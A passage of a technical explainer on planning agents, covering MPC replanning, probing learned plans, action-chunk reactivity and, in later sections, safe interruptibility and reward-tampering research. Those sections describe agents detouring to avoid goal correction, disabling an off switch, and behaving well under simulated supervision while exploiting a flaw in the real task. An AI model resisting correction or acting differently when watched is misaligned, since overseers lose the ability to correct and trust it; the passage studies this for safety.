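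The announced plan is the same shifted plan used in the stability proof for MPC. It meets the limit, so every vehicle always has at least one acceptable plan.

Suppose the vehicles plan two seconds ahead and replan every tenth of a second, and κ is 10. Each new trajectory may then differ from the announced one by at most 0.1. These differences can accumulate over 20 updates, so after two seconds a vehicle may be up to 2 away from its original planned position. Replanning twice as often reduces the limit per update to 0.025 and the limit after two seconds to 1. Anyone who approves the first plan is therefore approving a range of trajectories with known limits, rather than only the next action.

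Dunbar and Murray point out that because the vehicles have to stay near their earlier plans, their response can be only about as good as the first plan, which each vehicle makes by assuming that its neighbours apply no control. A sluggish first plan therefore makes the formation sluggish. The vehicles also need a shared clock and must transmit whole trajectories. A larger κ would seem to give them more freedom, but the theory then requires faster updates. The proof guarantees only that the formation gets close to its target and stays there. In simulations the vehicles converged well without any limit on how far they could depart from their earlier plans, so the limit may matter less in practice than it does for the proof.

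The theory also assumes that the vehicles' models are exact. When the state differs from the prediction, keeping to an announced plan can raise the cost much more. Suppose the controller in the two-step example has announced −2 and may change that action by at most 0.1. If the state is 4, as predicted, it applies −2.1 instead of −2.4, and the cost of its new plan rises from 25.6 to 25.8. If an unexpected push has moved the state to 7, it must apply −2.1 instead of −4.2, and the cost rises from 78.4 to 89.4. A practical system would need a rule for when a vehicle may depart from its announced plan, and a way to warn the others.

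### Plans inside networks without a planner

Some agents have something like a plan even though they have no search or explicit model to inspect. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban purely from reward. The network's activations form a grid that matches the board, and the network updates them three times before each move.

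Bush and colleagues looked in the network's activations for two facts about every square, namely the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of activations. Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle by itself. The probes predicted both facts far better than similar probes that were given the board instead. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before it moved, the probes' predictions improved as the network went on computing, as one would expect if the network was refining a plan.

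To find out whether the network used this information, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares along it, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level the long way:

| What the intervention redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random patterns, range over layers |
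|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

This applies the overwriting test for effective decisions to a plan that nobody designed. Overwriting the planned second action had no effect on the two-step controller's behaviour. Here, changing the stored route changed where the agent went, though Bush and colleagues had to repeat part of the intervention at every step.

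Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a person can read the plan in a network of the same design without a probe. The plan is stored in groups of activations that they call path channels. Each channel stands for a direction, and a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move that way from there. Some channels accurately predicted moves up to ten steps ahead, and others predicted later moves until the end of the level. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

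They also found that probes can be misleading. They tried to make the agent take a different action by editing its planned path, and succeeded 53.2% of the time using the channels but only 20.7% of the time using an earlier probe. The probe had given weight to activations that merely correlated with the plan, which can help predict what the agent will do but not change it.

The same problem arises with language models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting requires no plan. *Before the Choice* (2026) likewise warns that information about the future may be present in a model without influencing its response. Hanna and Ameisen therefore call something a plan only if it causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it. In Qwen-3 14B, they found activity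 that represented "accountant" before the model had written "an", and suppressing it made "an" less likely. Even the large models they tested seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets.

The plan also appears to cover few steps in a navigation test of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes recovered the next action up to 66% of the time but a complete sequence of five actions at most 7.3% of the time. Random guessing among four directions would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, so the model's activations contain some information about later moves. The probes may have missed further information, or the model may not yet have computed the later moves.

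## Interruption and new goals: speed of response and resistance

Someone who inspects a robot's plan and dislikes it can stop the robot or give it a different goal. An agent that replans at every step can respond to either sooner than one that commits to a course of action. But frequent replanning does not guarantee that the agent will adopt the new goal, and it does not determine whether the agent has a reason to prevent the change.

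### Three kinds of change

A van may park on the delivery robot's route, an operator may press its stop button, or the dispatcher may change the address. These events reach the robot in different ways:

- The van changes the state of the world. The robot's goal is the same as before.
- The stop button overrides the robot's actions. The streets and the goal are unchanged, so a planner with no information about the button would compute the same route again.
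- The new address changes the objective, and with it the values of all the places the robot could go.

An operator who confuses these events may drag the robot away from a doorway without changing its goal, and be surprised when it plans a route back. Dragging the robot changes only its state. The two-step controller did the same when it applied −4.2 after a shove moved it from 4 to 7. The controller would respond in the same way to a gust of wind, although its response to a person can look like defiance.

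### The wait for a decision point

Suppose an agent executes m actions between decision points, and each action takes one control period. A new order waits between 0 and m periods for the next decision point, or m/2 on average if it is equally likely to arrive at any moment. The agent then needs c periods to compute a new plan. If it keeps moving while it computes, it responds after m/2 + c periods on average and m + c at most.

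A robot that acts 20 times a second and executes ten actions at a time waits a quarter of a second on average, and half a second at most, before it starts computing.

Options vary in length, which makes the average wait longer than half the average option. A long option takes up more of the robot's time than a short one, so an order is more likely to arrive during a long one. If D is the duration of an option, the chance that an order arrives during an option of length d is proportional to d times the frequency of such options. The average wait within that option is d/2. Averaging over all lengths gives

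average wait = E[D²] / (2E[D])

| Durations of the options | Average duration | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 steps | 10 | 5 |
| 10% chance of ending after each step | 10 | 9.5 |
| Half last 2 steps, half last 18 | 10 | 8.2 |

In the last row, 90% of orders arrive during an 18-step option and wait nine steps on average, while the other 10% wait one step. If an option never ended, orders that arrived during it would wait forever.

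These waits occur when the agent considers stop signals and new goals only at decision points. An option's policy can still steer round the van at once, but a robot running a chunk open-loop has to wait in all three cases. An agent that uses its own switching rule to reconsider its option at every step also avoids the long wait, but it must compare options using values for the new goal.

Replanning only when something unexpected happens creates another difficulty, because a new goal may not trigger a new plan. AdaReP replans when the observed state departs from the predicted one. If a robot using this rule received a new address, its state would still match the prediction, so it would continue towards the old address until its stored plan ran out. A designer would need to make new orders trigger replanning too.

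### Stops that bypass the planner

A stop button wired directly to the brakes works without waiting for the planner to reach a decision point. Lee's cart, moving at 1 metre per second, still needs 0.25 metres to stop because of its momentum. If the signal first had to wait half a second for a decision point, the cart would travel 0.75 metres in total.

Cutting the power is also dangerous for some machines. A quadrotor would fall, and a robot arm might drop its load. Such machines need a policy for stopping as well as a stop signal.

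*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) bases its definition of an interruption on options. The definition includes a rule for when to interrupt, a policy to follow during the interruption, and a probability θ that the agent switches to that policy once the signal arrives. The policy might halt all motion or make the robot step back from a cliff.

A model predictive controller can keep a stopping plan ready. If its terminal set contains only states where the robot is safely at rest, the robot can stop safely by following the rest of the latest plan. This may take the full planning horizon, so a designer might also store a faster stopping plan. Both plans rely on a model accurate enough to predict where the robot will stop.

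### Reactivity in robots that run action chunks

In the recent paper *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li and colleagues tested how well the robot policy π0.5 responds to movement around it, using tasks such as picking a red cube from a conveyor belt. When the robot executed ten actions from each chunk and then stood still while it computed the next, it succeeded in 20% of conveyor trials. Methods that computed the next chunk while the robot was still moving succeeded in 60% to 75%.

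A robot that stands still while it computes wastes time and also reacts more slowly, because it takes a new observation every m + c periods instead of every m. With m = 10 and a computing time of c = 6 periods, the average response takes 14 periods if the robot stops to compute and 11 if it keeps moving. Shorter chunks do less to help a robot that stops to compute, because they also make it stop more often.

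The control rate matters too, since ten actions take half a second at 20 actions per second and a third of a second at 30. On the fast belt, which moved at 5 centimetres per second, raising the control rate from 20 to 30 increased the success rate of one method, ABPolicy, from 13% to 93% and that of another, FASTER, from 0% to 33%. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the difference for ABPolicy is too large to explain by chance.

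More frequent replanning could also prevent the robot from acting. One version of the policy barely moved the robot during the first steps of each chunk. When it replanned early, the camera image had hardly changed, so the new chunk started just as slowly and the robot stayed almost still. That version did best when it executed 15 actions from each chunk, while a version with less training did best with five.

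Nor did it help to shorten chunks whenever the policy was uncertain about its actions. A policy may be confident even though an object is about to move away. (*Commit While Futures Agree*, which had better results with adaptive lengths, compares predicted outcomes instead of actions.)

ABPolicy did best overall because it keeps the motion continuous from one chunk to the next. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, illustrate the problem of discontinuity with a robot whose old chunk goes over an obstacle and whose new chunk goes under it. By the time the new chunk is ready, the robot is already on its way over. Jumping to the new chunk requires a violent movement, and averaging the two produces poor actions.

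Their solution, real-time chunking, lets the robot keep moving while it computes. If computing takes d control periods, the method works as follows:

1. Begin computing a new chunk from the latest observation while the robot continues with the old one.
2. Fix the first d actions of the new chunk to match the old one, because the robot will have carried them out before the new chunk is ready.
3. Pull the actions after that towards the old chunk, with a weight that shrinks along the way.
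4. Generate the last m actions freely, because the old chunk does not reach that far.

In an example with 16 actions per chunk, d = 4 and m = 5, the first four actions have a weight of 1, the next seven have weights falling from 0.71 to 0.01, and the last five have a weight of 0. Like a warm start in MPC, this weighting keeps the new plan close to the old one unless there is a good reason to depart from it.

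A robot using real-time chunking performed the same motion 20% faster than a robot that paused between chunks. It could light a match even with a delay of more than 300 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports that the method's corrections take extra computing time, and avoids this by training the policy to handle delays.

A robot using real-time chunking still has a minimum reaction time of d control periods, because the first d actions of each new chunk are fixed. If it acts 50 times a second, starts computing a new chunk every 25 actions and needs 15 periods to compute each one (d = 15), it responds after 0.55 seconds on average and 0.8 seconds at most.

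The pull towards the old chunk could add to this delay when the goal changes, since the old chunk was made for the old goal. This is an inference from how the method works, not an experimental finding. When a new instruction arrives, a designer could remove the pull from every action except the first d.

### Taking up a new goal

A controller with an explicit cost function can switch to a new goal the next time it solves its optimization problem. Suppose the two-step controller is at 4 and about to apply −2.4 when an operator changes the target from 0 to 10. If both the stage cost and the final cost now measure distance from 10, the controller applies +3.6.

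But suppose the operator changes the stage cost and forgets to change the final cost, which still penalises distance from 0. The controller now applies only +1.6 and eventually settles at 6.67. Although it replans at every step, it never reaches the new target, because each plan is a compromise between the two goals. A longer horizon weakens the influence of the old final cost. The controller settles at 8.75 with three steps and at 9.82 with five.

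MuZero has a similar problem because it learned its values, policy and reward predictions by training on the old reward. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the three together, so an operator has no separate cost function to edit.

One outdated part can hide a better action. Suppose engineers gave MuZero correct rewards and values for a new goal but kept its old policy, which gives left a probability of 95% and right 5%. Under the new goal, left is worth 0.3 and right is worth 1. The scoring rule from the earlier puzzle treats an untried action's value as zero, so the first 54 simulations all go left, and a search with 50 simulations would never try right.

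*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) tested how well MuZero copes with new reward functions. It trained a version of MuZero on 10 or 45 tasks for a simulated robot arm and then tested it on tasks it had not seen:

| Number of training tasks | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks without more training | Success on new tasks after more training |
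|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 45 | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |

MuZero searched before every action, so frequent replanning did not prevent the drop. Outdated values only partly explain it. The agent also had to work out what each new task was, and its model had learned from data about other tasks. A new goal often requires unfamiliar behaviour, and He and colleagues found that the model was less accurate for such behaviour. A comparable agent that learned without planning did even worse on the new tasks, with success rates of 6.8% and 10.8%.

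### Reusing options for a new goal

When its goal changes, an agent that follows options can keep more of what it has learned. The option "drive to the station" still leads to the same place, though the reward the agent collects on the way and the value of arriving change.

In *Universal Option Models*, Yao, Szepesvári and colleagues (2014) separate the prediction of what an option does from the reward. Suppose an option drives three blocks and γ is 0.9, so the blocks have weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. With a reward of −1 per block, the option's reward is −2.71. If a new objective gives a reward of −5 for the second block because it passes a school, the option's reward becomes −1 − 4.5 − 0.81 = −6.31. The agent can calculate this immediately, without driving the route again.

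It still has to recompute the value of being at the station. If the new address is on the other side of town, the old value is wrong even though the prediction of the drive is right. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise treats option models as normally stable and the value function as the part that planning must update. In the four-rooms example, planning with hallway options took only a few passes, so this update can be quick.

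A related method, from *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), quickly evaluates a library of old policies under a new reward. The agent can then take the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. If the evaluations are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best single policy in the library. But if every old policy avoids the district where the new customer lives, the resulting policy may avoid it too.

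If the agent has no such models, it has to learn from experience again. In one experiment in *Options of Interest* (2020), an agent had to navigate to a coloured box, and the colour changed after 150 episodes. Options from the first task helped the agent learn the second faster, but it still needed further training.

Training can also make an agent less likely to try something new. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied language models that had to decide when to give up a familiar action that no longer worked. Reinforcement learning made them switch more often where switching helped and less often where it did not. But if switching was rare in the data the models first learned from, reinforcement learning made it even rarer, because it can reward only actions the agent takes.

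### When an agent has a reason to protect its goal

An agent may be slow to take up a new goal without tending to resist it, or able to take it up immediately but have a reason to prevent the change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this for agents whose reward function can change while they act.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the rewards it will receive, whichever reward function produces them. If it can alter that function, it may have a reason to make the rewards easier to earn. One remedy is to have the agent judge every future state by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing directly by changing the function.

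Such an agent may change its mind when someone replaces its reward function, so it is time-inconsistent. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning for this:

- A TI-considering agent predicts that its later self will pursue the new goal. ("TI" stands for time inconsistency.)
- A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions by its current goal.

Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of 20 for bringing the parcel to the original door and loses 1 for every block it travels. The shortest route is ten blocks and passes the dispatch office, where there is a 50% chance that someone will change the address. A detour of 12 blocks avoids the office.

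If driving to the new address also takes ten blocks in all, the TI-considering robot values the short route at +10 when nobody changes the address and −10 when somebody does. The average is 0 and the detour is worth 8, so it takes the detour. The TI-ignoring robot values the short route at 10, which is more than 8, so it drives past the office. If someone there changes the address, it goes to the new one.

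The general result depends on three assumptions:

1. The reward function is private, so it has no direct effect on the rest of the world. This fails if, for example, other agents can inspect it before deciding whether to cooperate.
2. The reward function is uninformative about how the world will behave. This fails if a user's correction also reveals a useful fact.
3. Rewards depend on the state of the world, and not on what the reward function will be later.

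Under all three assumptions, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it under just the first and third assumptions. The second is unnecessary because the agent plans as if it will never observe later reward functions.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on special tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The best behaviour for each kind of agent is:

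| Agent | Effect on the reward function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the rewards it receives | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Judges by its current function, TI-considering | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Judges by its current function, TI-ignoring | Passes the user and leaves the tiles alone | Diamonds |

However, the TI-ignoring agent takes no precautions against an accident that corrupts its reward function, and it may spend time moving rocks into the goal area and later have to take them out. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents is more important than letting the user change it.

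### Does a replanning agent ignore changes to its goal?

A standard model predictive controller resembles the TI-ignoring agent. It chooses all H actions in its plan using the current cost, as if that cost will still apply when it carries them out. If an operator changes the cost, the controller uses the new one the next time it plans. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that simulate the results of different policies and score them by their current reward function, which is close to what such a controller does.

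Judging from how it works, the controller seems to have no incentive to prevent a change of goal, but this depends on what the model and the terminal value contain.

If the model was trained on recordings in which an operator often stopped the robot near a certain door, it might predict that the robot will stop moving whenever it approaches that door. The planner would then look for a way round, as it does for a parked van, and so would avoid the operator without having any concept of an operator or a stop button.

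The terminal value could do the same if it was learned from past runs. A state where operators often stopped the robot would have led to less reward, so its estimated value would be lower. The planner would avoid that state even if the stop lay far beyond the planning horizon.

An agent that follows options can also be TI-ignoring. If it calculates its values on the assumption that its goal will stay the same, it has no reason to protect that goal. It may take longer to change course, because it waits for the option to end. How long an agent executes an option therefore affects how soon it responds, but does not by itself determine whether it has a reason to resist.

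Even an agent with no reason to resist can get in an operator's way. Its best route might block the stop button, or the operator might interrupt it when it has a heavy load half lifted. Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent with a scheduled nightly interruption should prepare for it, which may require a different solution from making the agent act as though it will never be interrupted.

### How past interruptions affect learned values

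Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not permanently bias what it learns. After enough training, it should perform as well as an agent that expects no further interruptions.

In their example, an agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, or move to a second state and earn 1 per step. An operator sometimes interrupts it in the second state and forces an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 without interruptions. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore learns to stay in the first state, where the operator won't interrupt it.

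Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm updates its values. After an action that earns r and leads to state s′, two common algorithms use these targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action the agent really took in s′)

Suppose an agent starts with the correct values for a world without interruptions. When it moves to the second state, Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whether or not the operator then interrupts. Sarsa's target is also 2 if the agent acts freely, but 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 if the operator forces the bad action. If the operator does this half the time, Sarsa's average target is 1.75, so moving now looks worse than staying.

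Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the operator's. The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the probability θ that it obeys an interruption must start below 1 and rise towards 1.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to other algorithms and tested them in two small grids. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent before it reached its goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but this would make many of its later actions random.

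| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, with actions from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, with the actions really taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which compare total rewards | Yes | No |

The algorithms that left the off switch alone did so because they ignored changes to their actions, which is also why they failed to avoid the whisky. The results also contradict a common rule of thumb that off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another, ignore interruptions and on-policy algorithms do not. Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, but they behaved differently.

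In a third test, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in a simulation before the real task, and ended the attempt if the agent exploited a flaw in the simulated task. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behavior arguably preferable because it exposes the fault in the reward.

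MuZero's value targets come partly from what actually happened, including ten steps of real rewards in Atari. Suppose each step normally earns 1, and an operator halts the agent for ten steps on half its visits to a certain place. Ignoring discounting, that part of the target falls from 10 to 5 on average. The network would learn a lower value for that place, and later searches would tend to avoid it. In board games, an interruption at any later point could change the final result and therefore the target.

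MuZero's search may therefore be TI-ignoring while its value network steers it away from interruptions. This is an inference from MuZero's training targets and from results for simpler algorithms, and it needs experimental confirmation. TD-MPC2 should be less affected because its value function is trained on the actions its policy would have chosen, much like the safely interruptible version of Sarsa. An MPC controller with a hand-written final cost has no learned values for interruptions to affect.

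The way the system records an interruption also affects what a learned model predicts. If an operator stops a robot that was about to drive east, the system can log the action as either "stop" or "drive east". If it logs "stop", the model can correctly predict that stopping leaves the robot where it is. If it logs "drive east", the model may learn that driving east does not work there, and even a planner with safely interruptible values would then look for another way.

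Options may give interruptions another way to affect learned values. A simple way to learn an option's value is to sum the rewards received while it ran, then add the value of the best option available at the end. That last term ignores future interruptions, as in Q-learning, but the sum includes rewards from any time the robot spent halted during the option. Longer options contain more interruptions. This could teach an agent to avoid options during which people tend to stop it, even though the same learning rule applied to single actions would be safely interruptible. Leaving interrupted runs out of the data may not fix this, because doing so is also likely to introduce a bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warn.
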